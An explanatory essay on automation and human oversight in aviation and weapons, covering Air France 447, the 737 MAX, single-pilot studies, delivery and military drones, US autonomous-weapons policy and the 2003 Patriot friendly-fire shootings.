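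The cockpit made the fault hard to identify. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed but displayed no message about it. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which could have suggested that the main danger was flying too fast. The flight director's crossbars disappeared and reappeared by themselves, at times commanding nose-up, and BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow them. In the dark, the other copilot could not easily see how far the pilot flying was pulling the side-stick. The stall warning had no clear visual counterpart, and it competed with another alert that had sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

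BEA compared the flight with thirteen other cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and A340s, though it did not apportion blame among the factors. All thirteen crews kept their aircraft within safe limits, so the disconnection alone does not explain the crash. But investigators found no sign that any of them had used the prescribed procedure, and crews in similar events often disbelieved the stall warning. The accident therefore can't be blamed only on two unusually weak pilots. The safety plan relied on a surprised crew to steady the aircraft, identify the fault and find the right procedure.

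### The Boeing 737 MAX

The automation disconnected on Air France 447, but on the Boeing 737 MAX it kept counteracting the pilots. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Boeing did not describe it in the pilots' manual.

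On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, and the flight-control software MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times with a switch on the control column, then handed over to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The previous evening, another crew met the same fault on the same aircraft, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely.

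Boeing then told airlines how to respond, but Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 still crashed on 10 March 2019. Its crew switched off the motor as instructed. By then they were flying too fast to move the tail with the hand wheel, so they switched the motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the company for not testing how pilots would react to the other alarms the same faulty sensor would set off. Before American regulators let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing kept MCAS but changed its software to compare two sensors and act only once each time the angle rises too high. It also limited how far MCAS could move the tail, so that pilots could always overcome it with the control column. Pilots are now told more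 about the system and train for its failure in a simulator.

### Landing by hand in fog

Airlines have two ways to land when the pilots can hardly see the runway. One is an automatic landing, in which several autopilots follow radio beams from the runway and raise the nose just before touchdown. The pilots watch and must be ready to climb away. A British Trident airliner made the first automatic landing with passengers in 1965.

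A head-up display lets the pilot land by hand using much the same data. A sheet of glass in front of the pilot's eyes shows symbols that appear to lie far ahead, so the pilot can see them and the runway without refocusing. One symbol shows where the aircraft is heading, and a small circle shows where it should head. The computer works out the circle's position from the radio beams and the aircraft's motion. The pilot steers to keep the first symbol in the circle all the way to the runway, and the display also shows when to raise the nose. If the approach goes outside its limits, the pilot gets a warning to climb away. The other pilot monitors the instruments. Alaska Airlines began landing passengers in fog this way in 1989.

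Automatic landing works in thicker fog than landing by hand with a head-up display. The most capable automatic systems need about 75 metres of visibility along the runway, compared with about 200 for a typical landing by hand with the display. But a pilot who is already steering does not have to take over suddenly or need time to get the feel of the controls.

The experiment by Casner and colleagues gives this idea some support, although it used an ordinary flight director. Pilots' minds wandered 12% of the time when they steered by its commands, compared with 20% on autopilot. But when pilots had to abandon a landing, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with the flight director and automatic thrust, and only 2 of 32 without the flight director. The researchers suspect that pilots have trouble with automatic thrust when the autopilot is off. They also doubt that following a flight director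 keeps a pilot's instrument skills sharp.

The same doubts apply to head-up displays. A pilot can follow the circle on the display accurately without asking whether it is in the right place, much as the pilot of Air France 447 may have followed the crossbars. In fog, the pilot can check the circle against the runway lights only in the last few seconds before landing.

### More involvement, less, or better design

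Skill and attention both improve when pilots fly more, which is the best argument for giving them more to do. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift, and the results for long-haul pilots fit that advice. The Lion Air crew who landed safely also show why it helps to have people who can switch off a faulty system. But pilots may make more errors when flying by hand. On arrival, the pilots Casner and colleagues tested missed 10% of their assigned altitudes by hand and 2% on autopilot, although with so few pilots this difference was not statistically significant.

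Air France 447 is also the best evidence for less pilot involvement. All the speed displays were correct again within about a minute. Software that held a safe pitch and thrust for that minute, without using airspeed, might have saved the aircraft. But designers have to foresee the fault. MCAS was also meant to handle a rare situation with software, and it crashed two aircraft because one bad sensor could trigger it.

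Better design has the strongest support because it addresses specific failures in both cases. Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and a plain message that the speeds disagreed would have met that standard on Air France 447. BEA also asked regulators to consider an angle-of-attack display and to require pilots to practice regularly recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. With these measures, the autopilot would still fly most of the time, but taking over would be less confusing.

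Design can't remove the need for practice and may increase it. Bainbridge suspected that operators may learn less about a process if its display is so clear that they hardly have to think. Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice in navigation and in diagnosing faults, perhaps on ordinary computers. The kind of practice also matters. Pilots who said their airline already trained them to deal with puzzling instrument readings did no better in the experiment than the others, possibly because such training repeats a few familiar failures.

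## Why airliners keep two pilots while small drones fly with none aboard

An airliner's autopilot usually takes over within minutes of take-off and flies until shortly before landing. It follows the route the pilots entered in the flight computer, while automatic thrust holds the speed. The pilots talk to air traffic controllers, steer around storms, lower the flaps and wheels, and deal with faults. They also take off by hand. Airbus has tested take-offs guided by cameras, but *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) lists automatic take-off among the functions still under research.

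Automatic landing works only where people have prepared for it. The runway needs accurate radio transmitters, and controllers must keep aircraft and vehicles away from the transmitters because nearby metal distorts their beams. The aircraft needs a working autopilot, plus a backup in the thickest fog, and the crew must have trained for the procedure. On an Airbus A320, the crosswind must not exceed 20 knots, well below the limit for manual landings. Crews therefore use automatic landing mainly in fog, when the air is usually calm, and make most other landings by hand.

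### From five crew members to two

Long-range airliners of the 1940s carried two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better voice radio made the radio operator unnecessary, and inertial navigation, which works out position from the aircraft's own movements, replaced the navigator. In the 1980s, computers that monitored the engines and displayed faults on screens took over most of the flight engineer's work. The main US pilots' union opposed removing the flight engineer, but a presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could fly the new jets safely.

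Those changes removed specialists whose work the pilots could do with better equipment. Removing a pilot is different because each pilot is also the other's backup. US rules require at least two pilots on airline flights. European rules require two on commercial flights with jets or with any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

### The European study of flying with one pilot

Aircraft manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider two ways of using fewer pilots. In the first, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. In the second, the aircraft carries only one pilot. EASA commissioned a study, published in June 2025 and led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

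For the first idea, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examines how about 25 situations that two pilots handle today, from a change of altitude to a fire, would differ if one pilot were asleep. It draws on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of European pilots, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. The solo period in the experiments lasted 150 minutes, including the time the other pilot needed to wake up and hear what had happened.

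The hardest problem was noticing that the pilot at the controls was unwell. In a 1971 experiment that simulated subtle incapacitation, such as confusion, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but would notice a problem much more slowly than a second pilot would, and cargo flights may have no attendants. Pilots in the survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, so the researchers assume the figure includes impairment from excessive fatigue.

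Flying alone also made pilots tired. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. With no colleague beside them to notice, several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

The resting pilot may be of little use at first, because sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. It did not measurably affect how crews handled a simulated engine fire, but few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask before losing the ability to act usefully.

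A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected this only after the other pilot came back. Using the toilet is also a problem, because healthy pilots go about every two hours on average and the solo period is longer than that.

EASA concluded that with current cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", which is weaker than finding that the idea is unsafe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned, so nobody could test whether those systems would solve the problems.

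The second idea looks much harder. Rutten and colleagues cite US accident data from 1980 to 1989, in which pilots on scheduled airlines became incapacitated 51 times and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. If the only pilot of an airliner collapsed near the ground, the aircraft would have to detect it almost instantly, then complete or abandon the take-off, choose an airport and land by itself. It would therefore need to be capable of flying without a pilot. The person aboard would mostly watch and wait in case something unforeseen required a decision, which is the job that Bainbridge thought automation makes hardest.

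A pilot on the ground could replace the second pilot in the cockpit, but the airline would save no labour if each flight had its own ground pilot. A ground pilot covering several flights could get bored and then suddenly overloaded, and the airline would depend on a radio link that somebody might jam.

Small jets already fly with one pilot, but US regulators have recently become stricter about it. On 29 September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets designed for two, according to *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft* (Htin, 2026). *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the exemption was 40 years old and covered roughly 1,250 aircraft. The German article *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) attributes the withdrawal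 to fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the operating conditions.

### Manufacturers, unions and the "smart cockpit"

Long flights carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns resting. Airbus presented solo cruising in 2022 as "an ambition for long haul flights", and manufacturers argue that automation already makes long stretches with one pilot possible. Manufacturers would sell the new aircraft, and airlines would hope to need fewer pilots. AviTrader reports that Andrea Boiardi of EASA has also described the most advanced aircraft, such as the Airbus A350, as suitable for solo cruising. But Rutten and colleagues expect little economic benefit unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts, and they found no sign of such a change.

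The pilots' unions say that commercial interests drive the single-pilot concept and that the study shows it is not ready, according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The unions also have jobs to protect, as the International Transport Workers' Federation openly says in *Safety Starts With 2*. It calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and warns that cuts among cabin crew, ground staff and air traffic controllers would follow. But the unions' main safety objections match the researchers' findings.

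EASA planned the "smart cockpit" as its next step, with systems that reduce the pilots' workload and monitor their alertness. Airlines would first use these with two pilots aboard, and EASA would consider smaller crews only if the data showed that the systems improved safety. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the agency moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. By October 2025 the work on the rules was "on hold", according to EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), so the 2030 date is no longer a firm target. In its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I* (2025), EASA said it expected a fully revised plan towards the end of 2026, to apply from 2027.

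### One failure in a billion hours

Certification rules for airliners say that a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" and must never result from a single fault. Official guidance puts this at about one in a billion flight hours for each kind of failure. The figure starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, and the guidance assumes that an airliner has about 100 possible kinds of catastrophic failure:

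$$10^{-6} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \div 100 = 10^{-9}$$

Aviation doctors use the same target for pilots' health. Under their "1% rule", an airline pilot may have up to a 1% chance of incapacitation in a year, or about one in a million per hour. The rule assumes that a collapse is dangerous only during the tenth of a short flight nearest the ground, and that the other pilot then fails to take over once in 100 cases:

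$$\frac{0.01}{8{,}760} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{100} \approx 10^{-9}$$

With one pilot and no automatic landing, the pilot's collapse at any point would be fatal, so the risk would be about one in a million per hour, a thousand times the target. Rutten and colleagues give a much lower incapacitation rate, 0.45 per 10 million flight hours, which would still be 45 times the target. Their figure is probably a slip, because at that rate the 51 airline cases in the 1980s would have taken over a billion flight hours, far more than US airlines flew.

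Similar arithmetic applies to faults that the automation cannot handle. Suppose one occurs every million flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year for 40 years has about a 3% chance of meeting one, so nearly all pilots could retire believing they had never been needed. But the world's airlines fly very roughly 70 million hours a year. Without pilots, they would lose about 70 aircraft a year to such faults, compared with about seven if pilots saved nine in ten.

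Pilots also cause accidents, as Air France 447 showed, and removing them would prevent those. The airlines' association IATA counted seven fatal accidents from all causes in 2024, so pilots caused at most seven that year. In the example, they prevent 63. Removing pilots would make flying safer only if the automation alone crashed less often than airliners with pilots do now, which is about once in ten million flight hours.

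Nobody knows how close current automation is to that rate, because pilots correct many problems before they become accidents. Testing cannot easily settle the question. Engineers would need about 30 million hours without a crash to show with 95% confidence that a system crashes less than once in ten million hours. To show that it crashes less than once in a billion hours, they would need three billion hours, or more than 40 years of all the world's airline flying.

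### Delivery drones

Delivery companies accept a much higher risk of losing an aircraft than airlines do. Wing delivers small packages with drones that weigh about five kilograms. Software plans the route and keeps the drones apart. At the customer's address, the drone hovers, lowers the package on a line and flies home. A pilot at a control centre watches the flights and can order a drone to wait, return or land, but does not steer it. Wing has had US approval for one pilot to oversee more than 20 drones at once. Because a pilot still oversees the flights, this is supervisory control rather than full autonomy.

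The ordinary US rules for small drones require the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight, and they allow each pilot to fly only one at a time. Delivery companies therefore had to get individual exemptions, as well as certificates like those of small airlines. In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules, known as Part 108, for flights beyond visual line of sight. They would cover drones of up to about 600 kilograms, flying no higher than 400 feet (about 120 metres). A company would get approval for an area instead of for each operation, and could show that its drones met industry standards without the full certification that airliners need. The rules would replace the licensed pilot with a "flight coordinator", who would watch and could step in, and an "operations supervisor", responsible for the whole service. Under the simpler of two kinds of approval, a delivery company could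 have up to 100 drones in the air.

Regulators can allow small drones to fly with no pilot aboard because a crash endangers fewer people than an airliner crash would. In December 2024, two Amazon drones fell during tests in Oregon after their sensors misread their height in the rain. The software registered a landing and switched off the propellers about 60 metres up. In October 2025, two more hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other. Nobody was seriously hurt in either incident. A similar error that switched off an airliner's engines in flight could kill everyone aboard.

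### Pilotless cargo and passenger aircraft

Larger aircraft without pilots exist too, but few fly routinely. In November 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engined cargo aircraft of about four tonnes, for 12 minutes in California with nobody aboard. Its automation handled taxiing, take-off and landing while a remote pilot supervised from about 80 kilometres away. The company's planned cargo service would also have remote pilots, partly to talk to air traffic controllers. EASA mentions "completely autonomous cargo aircraft" in its 2026 plan, but only as an emerging business that regulators will have to consider.

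In October 2023, China's aviation regulator certified the EHang EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft with no pilot's controls, and in March 2025 it allowed two companies to carry paying passengers. The aircraft makes short, low-altitude flights on preset routes, and staff on the ground monitor it. A regulator will therefore sometimes accept passengers on an aircraft without a pilot, at least when there are only two of them and they are never far from a landing place.

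### Garmin's emergency landing system

Since 2020, some small aircraft have also been able to land without a pilot in an emergency. Garmin's Autoland starts when a passenger presses a button, or by itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport by comparing runway length, weather, terrain and remaining fuel. It then sends radio messages to controllers, flies the approach, lowers the wheels, lands, brakes and stops the engines. Unlike an airliner's automatic landing system, it uses satellite positioning and needs no radio beams from the runway.

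Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, near Denver. A twin-engined King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, and the system started automatically. The pilots put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious. According to their company, they left Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know what had failed. The aircraft landed safely, although its automatic radio messages had wrongly reported that the pilot was incapacitated.

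The flight showed that the system could handle a real emergency from start to finish. It did not test a landing with nobody able to take over, since either pilot could have switched the system off. Autoland is now reaching larger aircraft. Textron expects US certification by the end of 2026 for an Autoland-equipped version of its Citation CJ4 business jet (AIN, 2026).

### Why the rules differ

| | Delivery drone | Small aircraft with Autoland | Airliner |
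|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Up to about 40 kilograms | A few tonnes | Tens to hundreds of tonnes |
| People aboard | None | Usually fewer than ten | Often more than 100 |
| Airspace | Mostly below 120 metres | Shared with other aircraft | Shared with other aircraft |
| Ending a flight early | Land nearby or fall, sometimes by parachute | Fly to a suitable runway | Fly to a long runway, possibly hours away |
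| People in charge | One on the ground for many drones | One or two pilots | Two pilots |

The number of people aboard matters most. Suppose a drone crashes once in 10,000 flight hours and one crash in 1,000 kills somebody on the ground. That is one death in ten million hours. If an airliner with 150 people aboard crashed once in the same time, it would cause 150 deaths, so the drone would kill far fewer people despite crashing a thousand times as often. Regulators apply similar reasoning to small aircraft with people aboard, and Rutten and colleagues give the smaller number of possible deaths as one reason for allowing a single pilot.

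Large cargo jets also carry two pilots, so passengers can't be the whole explanation. A cargo jet can kill many people if it crashes into a city or hits an airliner. It also shares busy airspace with aircraft whose pilots follow spoken instructions, whereas small drones mostly stay below that traffic. Large military drones fly with nobody aboard, but often in airspace that controllers keep clear of other aircraft.

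Much of the remaining difference comes from how each aircraft can end a flight. A small drone can reach a minimal risk condition in a minute or two by landing in an open space, and some can come down by parachute. An airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a long enough runway. Regulators have approved the A350 for routes that are up to about six hours' flight on one engine from the nearest suitable airport. If its automation failed at that distance, somebody would have to fly it by other means the whole way. An airliner version of Autoland could help if a lone pilot collapsed, but it would not check the pilot's decisions while the pilot was flying.

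Drone companies also have a stronger financial reason than airlines to remove the pilot. If two airline pilots together cost $450 an hour, each of 150 passengers pays $3 an hour for them. If each drone had its own pilot, a single lunch delivery would have to cover all of that pilot's time, which would probably cost more than the lunch.

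## Military drones and the decision to use force

An armed drone has two main jobs to automate, flying and deciding what to attack, while a delivery drone has only the first. People use the word "autonomous" for the automation of either job, so the table separates the two.

| System | What it is | Who steers | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | Large armed drone | A distant pilot, with an autopilot | People |
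| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Uncrewed jet that accompanies fighters | Onboard software, following a person's orders | People |
| Small attack drone with final guidance | Cheap explosive drone, common in Ukraine | A pilot, then onboard software | People |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Rapid-firing gun on a warship | The ship's crew | Software, unless the crew stops it |
| Harpy | Israeli drone that dives onto radars | Onboard software | Software, within limits that people set |

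### Flying a Reaper

The US Air Force flew the armed Predator drone until 2018 and still flies its larger successor, the Reaper. Traditionally, each mission has needed two kinds of crew. A launch crew near the runway, often overseas, controls the take-off over a direct radio link, then hands the aircraft to a pilot and a sensor operator. They work by satellite from a ground control station at a base such as Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The pilot steers, mostly through the autopilot, and fires the weapons. The sensor operator aims the cameras and keeps a laser on the target to guide the missile. Analysts at other bases study the video live. A Reaper can stay up for more than 20 hours, so several crews take turns before the launch crew lands it.

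The satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up. The picture has to go up to it and down again, and so does the pilot's response:

4 × 36,000 km ÷ 300,000 km per second ≈ 0.5 seconds

Video compression and the rest of the route raise the delay to between one and two seconds. The delay hardly matters while the drone circles at several thousand metres. During a landing at 50 metres per second, the aircraft would travel 50 to 100 metres before the pilot saw the effect of a correction. Late corrections can make the aircraft oscillate, as the Space Shuttle did on its third flight, so the launch crew lands the drone over the direct link.

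One "combat air patrol", which keeps an aircraft over an area around the clock, took about 170 people when the Air Force flew both types, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*. Filling one post day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so 170 people can fill about 40 posts at any moment. The same article gives a figure of about 260 people, including some 160 imagery analysts, for a patrol by the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone that takes off, follows its route and lands automatically. The Air Force spokesman who supplied the figures warned that the two kinds of patrol are hard to compare, because the Global Hawk collects far more. That larger volume is also why automatic flight saved so little labour, since people had to interpret the pictures.

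Military drones still require many pilots. Before the Predator retired, the Air Force had more Predator and Reaper pilots than pilots in any category of crewed aircraft, according to *The Air Force Risks a Drone Pilot Shortage, GAO Finds* (2020). GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Air Force's requirement for drone pilots had grown by 76% since fiscal 2013, while its requirement for fighter pilots stayed about the same. Air Force Times (2020) reported that the service met its target for new drone pilots in only one year between 2015 and 2019 and never met its target for new sensor operators. It also expected to replace 30% of its drone pilots every year.

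### Landing by hand and landing automatically

In 2004, Kevin Williams, a researcher at the FAA, reviewed accidents involving US military drones. The Army's Hunter took off and landed under the control of an "external pilot", who stood beside the runway and steered it like a model aircraft. Human factors contributed to about half of the Hunter's accidents, and in about two-thirds of those cases the external pilot made an error during take-off or landing. The Army's smaller Shadow took off from a catapult and landed automatically, and human factors contributed to only about a fifth of its accidents.

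The comparison suggests that automatic landing removes a common human error. It doesn't show that the Shadow crashed less often, because the figures describe the causes of accidents, not their rate per flight hour. There were also only a few dozen accidents for each type of aircraft.

Automation can move a mistake to an earlier stage. In 1999 the mission plan for a Global Hawk contained a taxiing speed of 155 knots, or nearly 290 kilometres per hour. After landing, the aircraft accelerated as planned, ran off the taxiway and broke its nose wheel. Many human errors also happen outside landing. In 2006 the US border agency was flying an unarmed relative of the Reaper when a control console froze. The pilot switched to the neighbouring console, where a lever that had controlled the camera now controlled the engine. The lever was set to cut off the fuel, and the drone crashed in Arizona.

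The Army's Gray Eagle, another relative of the Predator, takes off and lands automatically, and its operators are enlisted soldiers who are not pilots. Air Force pilots landed their Predators by hand, and the Air Force only later gave the Reaper an automatic system. Reaper crews can now take off and land over the satellite link because the onboard computer makes the quick corrections. The Air Force can therefore send fewer people overseas, although it still needs a crew to direct the mission.

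### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets meant to carry missiles or sensors alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A prototype first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A prototype in October. Their software can handle take-off, navigation and landing while a person on the ground monitors the flight. A separate program, called mission autonomy, turns orders into manoeuvres. In February 2026 an operator on the ground used such a program, from Collins Aerospace, to send orders to the YFQ-42A for more than four hours.

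In combat, the pilot of a nearby fighter could give a drone its orders. In a test over Nevada in October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an older General Atomics drone. The Air Force's early plans assumed two CCA per fighter. That ratio is low for aircraft that steer themselves, but the pilot must also fly the fighter, a task the fan-out formula leaves out.

A CCA needs much less help with flying than a Reaper does, but Air Force officials have said that a person will decide whether it fires. In an Australian test in December 2025, a similar aircraft, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, manoeuvred into position by itself and shot down a target drone with a missile after an operator aboard a command aircraft had authorised the attack.

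### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's main policy on the decision to use force is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" by itself after a person has switched it on. A weapon meets this definition even if an operator can watch it and call off the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but it may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to the selected target.

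The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a group of targets, but it must be a specific group. A missile sent against one formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, while one sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because the directive does not treat a model as a specific group. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the definition of autonomous weapons also excludes drones that merely fly without a crew, "fire-and-forget" bombs, and munitions that circle until the right moment to hit a target a person has chosen.

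Designers of both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association noted that neither version of the directive defines "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the policy's ambiguities. The wording is probably deliberate. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, writes for CNAS (2023) that the phrase has been central to the US position at the United Nations. It lets a commander exercise judgment in advance, by choosing where, when and against what to switch a weapon on, without requiring anyone to approve each shot.

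The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon either, although Lawfare describes a widespread belief that it does, even inside the Pentagon. A former official whose office rewrote the directive makes the same point in War on the Rocks, and adds that campaigners outside the Pentagon had the opposite impression and seemed to imagine a stockpile of killer robots. The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the forces use it. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request more instructions from the operator, which is roughly a weapon's version of a minimal risk condition.

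Four kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, and that target objects and not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way, an exception added in 2023
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

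The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". It is hard to know how much the process has constrained anyone. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that, after the revision, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons they had reviewed.

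### Pressure to change the policy

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the military to adopt AI faster, but also requires that its AI systems be controllable, meaning people can monitor and correct them when necessary.

Analysts disagree about how the update should define the term. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover software that picks targets and assigns weapons to them. Officials currently read the definition as applying mainly to the drone or missile, so a program that chose targets for a hundred simple drones might escape review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors a smaller update but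 sees the same confusion over what "autonomous weapons" means. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Congress has been considering firmer rules. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate panel then approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, the Arms Control Association reported in July 2026 (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

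The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomy. CSIS reports that its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had a budget of $225 million when it began in late 2025, and that the request for fiscal 2027 was about $54 billion. In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for working out the details (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congressional auditors found that Pentagon weapons projects with AI did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

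### Phalanx, Aegis and Harpy

Some weapons have selected and fired at targets by themselves for more than 40 years. Phalanx, a gun that protects warships from missiles, entered service with the US Navy in 1980. In automatic mode, its radar searches for approaching objects and its computer checks whether their speed and course make them a threat. The gun then aims, fires and corrects its aim by tracking both the target and its own bullets. The crew switches the mode on and can stop the gun.

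A ship has little time to respond to a missile that skims the waves, which may not appear over the horizon until it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second it arrives in 83 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in 28. Phalanx, the last line of defence, reaches only about 1.5 kilometres, so it has at most five seconds to stop the slower missile. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a missile fired by the Houthis in Yemen that had come within about 1.6 kilometres.

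Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, connects powerful radars to longer-range missiles. Its crews write rules in advance that describe a threat by its speed, height, direction and other features. They can then fire manually, let the computer prepare an attack that a person must approve, or let it attack anything that fits the rules unless somebody objects. The crew exercises most of its judgment in writing the rules and deciding whether conditions are dangerous enough to turn on the automatic mode.

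This is easier to accept than other uses of autonomy because the target is usually a missile, few civilians are nearby, and the crew knows the area and can switch the weapon off within minutes. Mistakes still happen. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx in automatic mode on a nearby frigate fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit the battleship.

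Israel's Harpy drone searches for enemy radars far from the people who launch it and dives onto one that matches its instructions. Users normally program it with specific objectives, but it can circle for up to two and a half hours before it attacks, according to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts (2021). Whoever launches a Harpy therefore has to predict what will be near the radar perhaps two hours later, whereas a Phalanx crew can see roughly what the gun is about to shoot at.

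### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot, a US Army missile system, defends troops and cities against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, about one in five of their targets, killing three airmen. These cases are the best-documented test of whether a person can stop an automated weapon from making a mistake when there is little time to act.

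On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The electronic signal that should have identified it as friendly was not working. A Patriot computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because its flight matched the designers' broad criteria for one. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not easily check with anyone who had a wider view. They had about a minute to act, believed a missile was heading for them, and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

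Soon afterwards a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy's and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes what happened on 2 April, when a Patriot computer reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, and its missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

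The Patriot crew had to approve the shot that brought down the Tornado, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the computer that had misclassified it. Sentry's operators caught faults because the ship tracked the vehicle's position independently. The Patriot crew had no such second source and far less time. In the F/A-18 case, only the launchers' standby setting was preventing an attack, and the officer took them off standby without intending to fire.

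False alarms were also likely because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired few missiles. If the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 sorties, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so almost a third of the alarms would be false. A crew trained mainly against real attacks would expect nearly every alarm to be true.

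In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended more human oversight and control of Patriot. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the system for decades, blamed training that taught crews to trust the computer and follow drills. The same over-reliance affects airline pilots. Investigators studied the cases in which crews failed to stop an attack on friendly aircraft, but nobody has published a comparable count of the friendly aircraft that crews recognised in time.

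### Jamming in Ukraine

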